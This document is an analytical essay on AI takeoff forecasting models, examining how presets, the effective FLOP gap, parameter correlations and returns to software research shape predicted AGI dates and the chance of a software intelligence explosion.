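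In 2010, Bryant and Robert Lempert published a worked example about a proposed renewable energy standard for the United States. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, repeats the analysis with their settings. Of 882 runs, 89 are cases of interest. PRIM cuts off about a tenth of the remaining runs at a time and arrives at a box with 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100%, compared with about 10% for the whole set. However, the box leaves out 44 of the 89 cases, so its coverage is only 51%, and it takes six conditions to describe. An analyst who wanted a scenario that people could remember might accept a lower density to get a larger box with two or three conditions.

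Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery*, a guide to the method, lists uses in water management, emissions reduction and climate adaptation. An analyst could also apply it to AI. Suppose a government's safety plan takes three years to carry out and officials will start only when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In Davidson's standard Monte Carlo analysis, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, so the plan would come too late in slightly more than half of the runs that reached full automation. The analyst could use PRIM to find what those runs have in common, perhaps a small gap combined with high returns to software research. Unlike a preset called "aggressive", the resulting scenario would show officials the conditions under which they should start earlier.

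Analysts who use scenario discovery often spread their runs evenly over the possible input values because they cannot agree on probabilities. A failure rate of 10% then means that 10% of the runs failed, and the real chance of failure could be much higher or lower.

Scenario discovery also finds only failures that the simulation can produce. Applied to the Full Takeoff Model alone, it would never find a data shortage, no matter how many runs the analyst used. It adds structural variety only if the analyst includes runs from several models, for instance by treating the choice of equations as another uncertain input, as Bankes had already proposed.

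### The cost of more mechanisms

Defenders of presets can reply that scenarios with different structures take a lot of work to build. The SSPs took years of work by demographers, economists and six modelling teams, while the AI Futures Project's forecasts can shift by more than a year in a single quarter. A set of AI storylines built as slowly as the SSPs might be out of date on publication. Bankes accepted that nobody can examine every plausible model and advised analysts to focus their limited resources on the cases most likely to change a decision. This advice is sensible, but it relies heavily on the analysts' judgement about which cases those are.

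Runs from different models are also hard to compare. When two presets share their equations, any difference in the result must come from the parameter values, and a user can find the cause by changing them one at a time. Two models may differ in their equations, units and definition of full automation, as GATE and the Full Takeoff Model do. A ten-year gap between their dates for full automation might reflect a real disagreement about how AI develops, or only that GATE includes physical work in its definition.

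Another risk is that stories multiply without evidence, since anyone can invent a mechanism. Each added detail makes a story less probable, even though it may make the story sound more likely. A data shortage followed by an investment slump cannot be more likely than a data shortage alone. The business students who forecast sales using scenarios found them useful but made larger errors, and better stories about AI could have the same effect. It would help to require some evidence that each storyline's mechanism already operates, and an observation that would count against the storyline.

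The reviewer who thought a jump was possible compared Davidson's model to an attempt in 1750 to forecast the industrial revolution without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still valued it as a baseline that people could criticise and check against events. The reviewer's own forecast depended on the mechanism. Takeoff would probably come sooner and faster than Davidson expected if new techniques can produce jumps, but it could be slower if progress follows something like the Full Takeoff Model, because Davidson may have underestimated the gap.

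Forecasters can combine views like these by giving each mechanism a probability and then using a distribution of parameter values within it. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance to a world in which a new technique produces a jump, and in that world a 60% chance of full automation by 2030. In the other 75%, the Full Takeoff Model applies and the chance is 10%. The total is

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 22.5%.

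All of these inputs are guesses, and the 25% is the hardest to defend. Given these guesses, two thirds of the chance of early automation comes from the jump, so a government that relied on a surge in investment as its warning would probably miss most of those cases.

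## Whether aggressive is one direction, and how likely the extremes are

In the Full Takeoff Model, "aggressive" refers only to the length of takeoff, although the preset names suggest slower or faster AI progress overall. Some values that shorten takeoff also make AGI arrive later. Davidson points this out in two footnotes, with a narrow effective FLOP gap as the main example.

### What a narrow gap does

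If the AGI training requirement stays at 1e36 FLOP, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 1e32 FLOP when the gap is four orders of magnitude, but only at 1e34 when the gap is two. With the smaller gap, developers need to scale up less to get from 20% to 100%, but they need a hundred times as much effective compute to reach 20%. Until then, AI does less of the research and attracts less investment. When Davidson shortened takeoff by two years in this way, full automation came three years later, so takeoff started five years later.

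The 2025 update starts from the other end of the scale, with the effective compute needed to automate 1% of AI research tasks. Its conservative scenario puts this at about 1e27 FLOP. A gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% then puts full automation at 1e33 FLOP, and a gap of 4.5 puts it at about 3e31. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, developers need 5.6 years to cross the wider gap and 4.2 years to cross the narrower one, so here the smaller gap brings AGI forward by about 1.4 years.

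The forecaster behind the update knew that the playground would have given the opposite result. The update's spreadsheets left out most of the help that weaker AI gives to research, so a narrow gap could not reduce that help in their calculations.

A narrow gap can make AGI arrive earlier even in a model that includes this help. The critic who asked for "bridging premises" kept the 20% mark at 1e32 FLOP in the Full Takeoff Model and shrank the gap to almost nothing, so that AGI also needed about 1e32 FLOP. Takeoff then lasted just over nine months, and AGI came a little over a year earlier than with the best-guess values.

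| What stays fixed | Change in the gap | AGI training requirement | AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Narrow enough to shorten takeoff by two years | Unchanged | Three years later |
| Compute needed to perform 20% of tasks | From 4 OOMs to almost none | From 1e36 to 1e32 | A little over a year earlier |
| What 2024 AI can do | From 6 OOMs to 4.5, counted from 1% of tasks | From 1e33 to 3e31 | About 1.4 years earlier |

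The choice of which end of the gap to fix depends on which the forecaster knows more about. Someone who trusts comparisons with the human brain will fix the AGI requirement, while someone who trusts tests of existing AI will fix the starting point. Given the same new evidence that the gap is narrow, such as a study showing that jobs are hard to partly automate, these two forecasters could move their AGI dates in opposite directions.

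The reversal also affects which futures the presets cover. Davidson thinks that avoiding AGI until 2060 probably requires both a large training requirement and a narrow gap. Because a large requirement is a conservative value and a narrow gap is an aggressive one, a preset that moves every value in the same direction misses the combination he considers most likely to produce late AGI. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer asked for a warning about this wherever the report or the playground compares more and less aggressive runs.

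An early AGI and a short takeoff also cause different problems. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* lists problems a short takeoff would cause. Researchers would have less time to study AI similar to the kind that could threaten humanity. Governments and companies would see fewer warning signs, which would make it harder for them to agree on a response, and large imbalances of power could emerge more easily. The deck is unsigned but almost certainly Davidson's, because it has the same table of growth rates as his report and, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, he presented the draft at GovAI in March 2023.

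An early AGI leaves less time to prepare before takeoff begins, even if takeoff is slow. A university that needs six years to train safety researchers should therefore care mostly about when AGI arrives, while a regulator that plans to learn from near-AGI systems should care mostly about how long takeoff lasts. An aggressive preset would have a wide gap for the university and a narrow gap for the regulator.

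Slow deployment has a similar double effect. It is conservative in that it delays AI's influence on the economy. But it also shortens the time between AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output and AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to. Davidson expects this period to be many years shorter than in the model because of deployment delays. The dangerous AI could even arrive first, because developers would train stronger AI while firms were still slowly adopting weaker AI.

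### The formula for lower levels of automation

The effect of the gap depends partly on a formula in the Full Takeoff Model's code. A user enters the compute needed for 100% automation, which the code calls *top*, and the gap. The code then calculates the requirements for all lower levels, using a quantity called *unit*:

unit = gap^(1/7).

The requirement is top / unit^4 for 50% of tasks and top / unit^7, which equals top / gap, for 20%. Below 20%, the code uses top / unit^8.5 for 10% of tasks, top / unit^9.5 for 5% and top / unit^10.5 for the point where automation begins. It interpolates between these points.

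The formula therefore uses the distance between 20% and 100% to set the distances below 20% as well. Dividing the requirement for 20% by the one for 5% gives

unit^2.5 = gap^(2.5/7).

If a user widens the gap and keeps the 20% requirement fixed, the 5% requirement has to fall.

The critic gave an example of why someone might do this. AlphaStar, an AI that learned to play the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as GPT-1, an early language model, but took about four orders of magnitude more compute to train. A forecaster might conclude that language models will be enough for 20% of tasks but that the hardest tasks will need compute-heavy training like AlphaStar's. They would then raise the AGI requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 and the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, which leaves the 20% requirement at 1e32.

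This reasoning gives no grounds for thinking that easy tasks have become easier, but *unit* rises from about 3.7 to 10, and the compute needed for 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about 12, from 3.7e30 to 3.2e29 FLOP. Wake-up, which happens at 6%, comes about 2.5 years earlier, and so does the surge in investment.

Wake-up can come earlier even if a user makes both AGI and the 20% mark harder to reach. The critic started from the values of the 2023 forecaster who had lowered the AGI requirement to 3e29 and the gap to two orders of magnitude. Increasing the AGI requirement to 1e33 and the gap to five orders of magnitude raises the 20% requirement from 3e27 to 1e28, but the 5% requirement falls by a factor of about 3.5 and investors wake up sooner.

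The critic's alternative formula removes this effect. For automating less than 20% of tasks, it sets each requirement to a fixed fraction of the 20% requirement: about 0.139 for 10% of tasks, 0.037 for 5% and 0.01 for the start of automation. The requirement for 50% is a weighted average of the 20% and 100% requirements, with about 99.5% of the weight on the 20% requirement. The critic chose the fractions and weights so that both formulas give the same results at Davidson's best guesses.

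| Share of tasks | Both formulas, best guess | Davidson's formula, harder AGI | Critic's formula, harder AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 5.2e33 | 1e35 | 5.1e36 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 3.2e30 | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 3.7e30 | 3.2e29 | 3.7e30 |
| Start of automation | 1e30 | 3.2e28 | 1e30 |

With the critic's formula, takeoff in the harder case lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6, probably in part because the compute needed for half of all tasks is about fifty times higher.

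The formulas also disagree about what happens if the gap almost disappears, for instance because one technique takes AI from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. Davidson's formula then also puts the lower levels closer together, which delays wake-up by three years, so AGI comes only a little over a year earlier. The critic's formula doesn't change when wake-up happens, and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier.

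One point in favor of Davidson's version is his suggestion to the critic that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably more bunched together below it as well. The critic's formula rules this out, though the critic presented it mainly to expose a hidden assumption. But Davidson chose the shape of his curve partly for convenience. He expects the distance between 1% and 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance between 20% and 100%, while his formula makes the entire distance below 20% only half as large as the distance above it, in orders of magnitude. The forecaster behind the 2025 update also tried a smoother curve and found that it had little effect on the date of full automation.

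These findings are compatible, because the choice of formula matters little near the best guess and more as the settings move away from it. The conservative and aggressive presets therefore depend most on a curve that nobody has tested.

If the AGI requirement stays fixed, the most conservative gap brings the investment boom closest. For example, a user could leave the requirement at 1e36 FLOP and enter a gap of eight orders of magnitude, the top of Davidson's plausible range. By his formula, wake-up then takes only about 2e25 FLOP, roughly eight times the 3e24 run he cites as already completed. With these settings, the 3e24 run would already automate about 2% of tasks, so his Monte Carlo program would probably have rejected the combination.

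### Many unusual values at once

A single unusual value may be quite likely, but a conservative or aggressive preset combines many of them. The probability of the combination depends on how many factors there are and how strongly they are correlated.

Suppose a result is the product of *n* factors. The logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, and all the curves are equally wide. Each factor's 10th percentile is then 1.28 standard deviations below its median. Setting all of them there moves the logarithm of the result by 1.28*n* of these standard deviations. The result's own spread is usually less than *n* times that of one factor, because high draws of some factors offset low draws of others. If the correlation between any two factors is *c*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together, the result lies

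1.28*n* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*)

standard deviations from its median. The table shows the probability of a result at least that extreme in the same direction.

| Factors at their 10th percentile | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 16 | less than 0.0001% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

With six factors, the probability of a result this extreme is about 0.1% if the factors are independent and about 5% if *c* is 0.5. The probability that all six independent factors are at or below their 10th percentiles is one in a million. Other combinations, with some factors further out and others closer to their medians, can produce an equally extreme result, and together they are several hundred times as likely.

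More extreme inputs make the combination rarer. Setting six factors to their 5th percentiles would give a result with a probability of about one in 36,000 if the factors were independent, or 1.6% if *c* were 0.5.

If the correlation is high, the number of factors hardly matters. Going from two factors to sixteen reduces the probability only from 7% to about 4% when *c* is 0.5, but by a factor of more than 100,000 when the factors are independent. Someone who calls an aggressive preset absurdly unlikely is therefore assuming that the factors are only weakly correlated.

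There are good reasons to expect some correlation between parameters. If investors become enthusiastic about AI, spending on chips, software research and training runs will probably rise together. But there is no obvious reason why the relationship between brain size and intelligence should be correlated with how quickly companies can build chip factories. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis included some correlations, which he thought were probably too high.

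Counting parameters can exaggerate the problem, because some of them barely affect the result. METR compared the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with the eight in its own simpler version and warned that complex models can be harder to understand and more sensitive to their assumptions. If all the parameters were independent and equally important, setting eight to their 10th percentiles would give a result so extreme that the chance of one at least as extreme is about one in 7,000. With 33 parameters, the chance would be less than one in a trillion. Real models are far from meeting those conditions. If one parameter accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, setting every parameter to its 10th percentile gives a result close to the 10th percentile of the model's results.

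The calculation also assumes that every factor pushes the result in the same direction, but for the AGI date the gap pushes the other way. A preset can therefore be extreme in its takeoff duration and only fairly unusual in its AGI date. For example, six independent factors might all be set to shorten takeoff, with five of those settings making AGI earlier and the sixth making it later. A takeoff that short would have a probability of about 0.1%, while an AGI date that early would have a probability of about 2%.

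An author who wants a preset to represent the 10th percentile of the result should choose milder inputs. With six factors, each should be at about its 30th percentile if they are independent, or about its 16th if *c* is 0.5. Both sets of values would look rather mild for a preset labelled "aggressive".

The 2025 update changed about four inputs at once. If each was at its 10th percentile in the aggressive scenario, the probability of a result at least that aggressive would be about 0.5% if the inputs were independent and about 5% if their correlation was 0.5. The forecaster called the outer scenarios "very aggressive" and "very conservative" but hoped they would capture a range of likely outcomes. Without percentiles for the inputs, readers cannot tell which description fits better.

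### Takeoffs of half a year, three years and sixteen years

The slide deck contains a much simpler set of runs, in which only the "difficulty gap" (its name for the effective FLOP gap) and the speed at which developers cross it vary. The length of takeoff is the gap divided by the speed.

| | Gap | Speed | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | about 1 OOM | about 2 OOMs a year | about 0.5 years |
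| Median | about 3.5 OOMs | about 1.3 OOMs a year | about 3 years |
| Conservative | about 8 OOMs | about 0.5 OOMs a year | about 16 years |

The median speed is based on the past decade, when effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed about 0.5 of that, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper compute 0.1. In the deck's takeoff estimate, spending contributes only about 0.3 because budgets and the supply of chips are limited. AI's help with research doubles the other two contributions to about 0.8 and 0.2, which brings the total to 1.3 orders of magnitude a year.

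Each outer row combines an extreme gap with an extreme speed. Pairing every gap with every speed gives six more takeoffs, in years:

| Gap | 2 OOMs a year | 1.3 OOMs a year | 0.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3.5 OOMs | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 8 OOMs | 4 | 6.2 | 16 |

The published rows run along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Changing only the gap gives takeoffs from 0.8 to 6.2 years, an eightfold range. Changing only the speed gives a fourfold range, and changing both gives a 32-fold range. A planner who sees only the published rows would miss the scenario in which developers cross a wide gap quickly. In that scenario, the difference between early AI and AGI is enormous, but progress is twice as fast as in the past decade, so takeoff lasts four years, not far from the median of three.

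The diagonal is still a reasonable choice if narrow gaps tend to come with high speeds, as Davidson argues in his report that they do when AGI is easy to train. But then the deck ought to include that argument, because the plausibility of the outer rows depends on it.

Davidson's own distributions give an idea of how likely such takeoffs are. The table places the deck's three durations among the percentiles of each distribution:

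| Distribution | 0.5 years | 3 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Monte Carlo, whole economy | 1st to 10th | about 50th | 90th to 99th |
| Standard Monte Carlo, hardware and software research only | below 1st | 20th to 50th | 90th to 99th |
| Monte Carlo with lower training requirements, whole economy | 10th | 50th to 80th | 90th to 99th |
| Davidson's adjusted beliefs, whole economy | 10th to 20th | 50th | 80th to 90th |

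The deck's outer rows, half a year and 16 years, both fall outside the 10th to 90th percentile range of the standard analysis but inside its 1st to 99th percentile range. Rough interpolation puts them near the 4th and 95th percentiles, so about one run in eleven would be more extreme. Setting two weakly correlated factors to their 10th percentiles would give a similar result.

But under Davidson's adjusted beliefs, a takeoff shorter than half a year and a takeoff longer than 16 years each have a probability between 10% and 20%. By the same rough interpolation, the chance of a takeoff outside the deck's range is about one in four. A reader who treated that range as the limits of what could happen would be badly overconfident by Davidson's estimates.

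The Full Takeoff Model's presets are further out in the standard analysis. With medium timelines, takeoff lasts 0.4 years under the aggressive preset, close to the 1st percentile of 0.3, and 27 years under the conservative one, close to the 99th percentile of 28. The presets are still much less extreme than a calculation with sixteen independent factors would suggest, partly because the parameters are correlated and partly because a few of them dominate the result. The Monte Carlo analysis also varied the training requirement widely, while these two presets kept to medium timelines, so some runs could produce shorter or longer takeoffs than the presets do. If Davidson set the correlations too high, as he suspected, the presets are even more extreme than these percentiles imply.

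How extreme a run is can also depend on how takeoff is measured. A half-year takeoff is unusual for the whole economy, but it is shorter than at least 99% of the runs when measured only over hardware and software research, where takeoff usually starts earlier.

### How much each setting matters

Davidson's sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses, so it cannot show how the settings combine. With the deck's numbers, slowing progress from 1.3 to 0.5 orders of magnitude a year lengthens takeoff by 4.3 years at the median gap of 3.5, but by only 1.2 years at a gap of one and by 9.8 years at a gap of eight. A chart that gives only the 4.3-year figure makes speed look equally important whatever the gap.

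The reviewer of Davidson's draft asked for one or more of the following:

1. The effect of each parameter on takeoff speed and the AGI date, averaged over the possible values of all the others.
2. The same for the interaction between each pair of parameters, meaning how far the effect of one depends on the value of the other.
3. The correlation between each parameter and the results across all the Monte Carlo runs.
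4. The same correlation for each pair.

In the deck's example, the first request would replace 4.3 years with an average of 5.1 if the three gaps were equally likely. The second would show that speed has eight times as large an effect with the widest gap as with the narrowest. It would also take the most work, because the Full Takeoff Model's sixteen main parameters form 120 pairs. Most of the interactions are probably small, and an author could publish only the largest.

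As the reviewer explained, the third request sounds much like the first but addresses a different question. Averaging shows the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed, whereas in the Monte Carlo runs other parameters change along with it.

Changing the gap alone and correlating it with AGI dates across the Monte Carlo runs could give opposite results, so both are useful. If the AGI requirement stays fixed, narrowing the gap delays AGI. Across the runs, however, narrow gaps tend to come with low requirements, which bring AGI forward. In Davidson's three calculated dates, full automation moves from 2038 to 2050 as the requirement rises from 1e33 to 1e39 and the gap widens from three orders of magnitude to six. Someone who looked only at these dates might think that wide gaps delay AGI, but widening only the gap in the playground brings AGI forward.

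### Percentiles on the label

Knowing the correlations between the inputs could help settle much of the dispute over how extreme the presets are. Davidson's report links to the full table of correlations in his Monte Carlo analysis, so a critic can dispute particular numbers. The slide deck and the 2025 update give no correlations for their sets of three presets, although the chance of a conservative or aggressive run can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on them.

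The second is a percentile for each preset's results. Davidson already had 10,000 runs, so finding the percentile for takeoff length would only require counting the runs with a shorter takeoff than the preset's. The date needs a separate percentile, since a run with an unusually short takeoff may have an ordinary date. The label also has to name the distribution, because a takeoff of half a year is at the 10th percentile with the lower training requirements but well below it in the standard analysis.

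Percentiles might also change which runs authors publish. If the aggressive preset's takeoff fell at the 2nd percentile, an author could keep it as a stress test and add a milder run at the 10th. For the AGI date, the author could add a run with a large training requirement and a narrow gap, the combination that Davidson associates with no AGI before 2060.

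## Whether new settings change the course of events or only its speed

Two runs of a model follow the same course of events if one is only a faster or slower version of the other. To check, a reader can list the milestones in each run, such as the points at which AI can do 20%, 50% and 100% of cognitive tasks, and divide the time to each milestone by the length of the whole run. The runs differ only in speed if they have the same milestones, in the same order and at about the same fractions of the way through. Otherwise, the settings have changed the course of events.

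### The test applied to the 2023 runs

The three takeoffs in the 2023 slide deck, which last half a year, three years and 16 years, pass this test perfectly. In each, developers move at constant speed across the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do them all. The formula in the Full Takeoff Model's code puts the 50% mark three sevenths of the way across, measured in orders of magnitude, however wide the gap is. AI can therefore do half of all tasks after 43% of the takeoff, which is about 11 weeks into the fastest run and almost seven years into the slowest.

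In the Full Takeoff Model itself, the speed changes during a run. Davidson's published takeoff durations allow two comparisons:

| Timeline and preset | Research takeoff ÷ whole-economy takeoff | Takeoff without AI automation ÷ takeoff with it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, aggressive | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Medium, best guess | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Medium, conservative | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Short, best guess | 1.2 | 4.5 |
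| Long, best guess | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Takeoff lasts longer for research than for the whole economy in every run. The ratio of the two durations is nearly the same under the conservative preset as under the best guess, even though the conservative takeoff lasts more than five times as long. The aggressive preset gives a different ratio, 1.5, but Davidson rounded the durations to tenths of a year, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.2.

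AI's contribution varies more between the two runs. AI automation shortens the conservative takeoff by a much smaller proportion than the best-guess one, so the runs differ in more than speed, and human investment accounts for more of the progress in the conservative run.

The order of the automation milestones is weak evidence that the presets change only the speed of events, since the automated share only rises and must reach 20% before 50%. Milestones for economic growth are a harder test, and the presets fail at least one. The reviewer noticed that the conservative preset removed explosive growth. Because explosive growth happens in one run and never in the other, rescaling time can't make the two runs match.

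### A threshold in the returns to research

Explosive growth can disappear because feedback loops have thresholds. The clearest example is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without any additional chips. Suppose AI has taken over all software research. Let *R* be the total amount of research so far and *S* the quality of the software. The *returns to research*, *r*, are the number of times software quality doubles when *R* doubles, so

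S ∝ R^r.

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research per year, dR/dt, is therefore proportional to *S*, which gives

dR/dt = k × R^r,

where *k* is a constant. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

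The table shows how many years software needs to improve by various amounts if it starts at a pace of one doubling a year:

| Returns, *r* | 2-fold | 32-fold | About 1,000-fold | About 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 62 | 1,280 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With returns (*r*) of 1.25, the equation reaches infinity after 7.2 years. A 32-fold improvement takes about ten times as long as the first doubling when *r* is 0.7, five times as long when it is 1, and less than four times as long when it is 1.25. A change of speed would multiply all the times for a given *r* by the same number, so it could not produce these different ratios. Changing *r* alone therefore changes the course of events without changing the equations, which is the best argument against the view that presets can only produce one course of events.

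Runs with returns just below and just above the threshold of 1 would be impossible to tell apart in the first decade, even though the first slows down forever and the second eventually reaches infinity. Software takes 10.4 years to improve a thousandfold with returns of 0.99 and 9.7 years with returns of 1.01.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches the limits set by computation and physics. With GATE's default software ceiling of four orders of magnitude, the explosion in the run with returns of 1.25 becomes a temporary speed-up of only about a quarter. Progress is fastest when software has improved nearly a hundredfold and is back to its starting pace after a thousandfold improvement. The run with returns of 0.7 still looks very different, since it has slowed to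 about a fourteenth of its starting pace by the time software has improved a hundredfold.

Training time is another limit. In the run with returns of 1.25, the twentieth doubling of software quality takes 24 days, while training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each round of the feedback loop takes the *generation time*. He proves that progress cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero, however large the improvement in each round. Developers could shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far that can go.

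Ord also found a kind of growth that no value of *r* can produce. If capability *A* follows the equation

dA/dt = A × log(A),

it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. A user who can only adjust the exponent in a power law will never see this outcome, because every exponent above 1 leads to infinity and every other exponent gives exponential growth or less.

### Compute and human bottlenecks

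The simple loop assumes that AI researchers need only the chips they run on, but in practice they also need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion requires both that labour can substitute well for experimental compute and that AI improves itself faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, worked out what a moderate compute bottleneck would do. They assumed that more researchers always help, but that progress is slower if experimental compute does not grow as well. In their equation, the returns that matter are

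(1 − ε) × r,

where ε is the weight of compute in research. They estimated ε at about two thirds from the share of research money that AI companies spend on compute. This divides *r* by three, so *r* would have to be above 3 for an explosion. If researchers cannot do without more compute at all, progress is eventually limited by the supply of chips, and no value of *r* is high enough.

Some research tasks may also continue to need people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates AI's *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, from its *efficiency*, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires returns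 above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how quickly software improved with how quickly research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a measure of effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates were all above 1. They then tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on compute after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, while training efficiency improved at about 1.1. With a weight of two thirds on compute, this gives

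r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The same researchers thus ended up on both sides of the threshold, depending on how they measured effort.

Tadepalli measured research effort by staff numbers alone and looked mainly at the cost of running AI, because lowering that cost adds AI researchers. Efficiency grew at about 0.92 a year and staff at 0.86, so the returns to efficiency were 1.07 (0.92 divided by 0.86).

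| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI, and laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's range was even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates also includes a range of 1 to 4 from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 1.2 for computer vision from Davidson and Tom Houlden, and an older estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Only two of these ranges stay at or above 1.

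For capability, Tadepalli started from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. Better software accounts for a little under half of the trend, and more compute for the rest. The resulting estimate of returns to capability was 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This calculation depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research as a whole, so it is weaker evidence than the size of the number suggests.

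In 200,000 random draws, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Only the return to efficiency was too low for an explosion in 37%, only the return to capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, partly because the data are noisy and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Still, the draws split almost evenly between futures with and without an explosion, while a single central preset would show only one of these outcomes.

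All these estimates could be biased. Those based on papers or on staff at one company leave out ideas from other fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress in software may come from better data, or from a few algorithms that help more as training runs grow. Progress from those algorithms would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing, so *r* in a software-only explosion would be lower than the historical record implies.

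If *r* stays well above 1, progress could accelerate very quickly. Chan and colleagues took the average of Ho and Whitfill's three paper-based estimates and assumed that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. In their calculation, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after 17 months software improves ten times as fast as at the start. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allowed for more uncertainty. They estimated a probability of about 60% that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

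These calculations begin with fully automated research, which has not happened yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the existing loop, which still includes people, is already strong enough to accelerate on its own. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point increase in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. That figure has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining partway through a run, a change that a fixed *r* rules out.

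### Which side of the threshold the presets are on

The best-guess preset sets software returns to 1.25, as do GATE's default settings and the 2025 update. The 2023 forecaster's optional value is 2.5. All of these are above 1, and the aggressive preset must be too, since higher returns make takeoff shorter.

The conservative preset probably uses a value below 1. It would only need to be a little more than a fifth lower than the best guess, and the low end of nearly every published range is well below 1. If Davidson's conservative value is a 5th percentile, as Epoch AI describes it in its instructions for the code, it would be below 1 in most of these distributions. This may be part of the reason explosive growth disappeared when the reviewer loaded the preset.

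But the returns that matter for the loop depend on other parts of the Full Takeoff Model as well as the number on the slider. If the returns of 1.25 apply to research after the parallelisation penalty of 0.7, the returns for the loop are 0.7 × 1.25, or about 0.88. Dividing by three for Ho and Whitfill's compute bottleneck reduces 1.25 to 0.42, and even the forecaster's 2.5 to 0.83.

Hardware has the opposite effect, because AI speeds up hardware research too. Davidson puts returns to hardware research at about 5, far enough above 1 that better chips and growing investment could sustain an acceleration even with software returns of 0.7. The acceleration would take longer, because manufacturers have to build the chips. A preset can therefore be below the threshold for explosive growth when only software is counted, but above it when hardware and investment are included.

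### GATE with more obstacles

GATE's software returns are also above 1, at 1.25, but GATE cannot produce the kind of software intelligence explosion people usually imagine, because its research depends on spending. Epoch AI notes that improving software by several orders of magnitude in a year would require the world economy to grow by roughly 1,000% a year. Two models with the same software returns can therefore allow different outcomes.

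In June 2025, Epoch AI tested how much GATE's results depend on its optimistic assumptions. It compared the model's default run with one that added all three of its optional obstacles: research benefits that developers cannot capture, doubtful investors and immobile workers. In the second run, investors initially saw a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks.

In the default run, growth exceeded 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. It became explosive, which Epoch AI defines as more than 30% a year, when AI had automated 50% to 70%. With the obstacles, the world economy grew by 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the 20th century. Growth still became explosive, but only around full automation.

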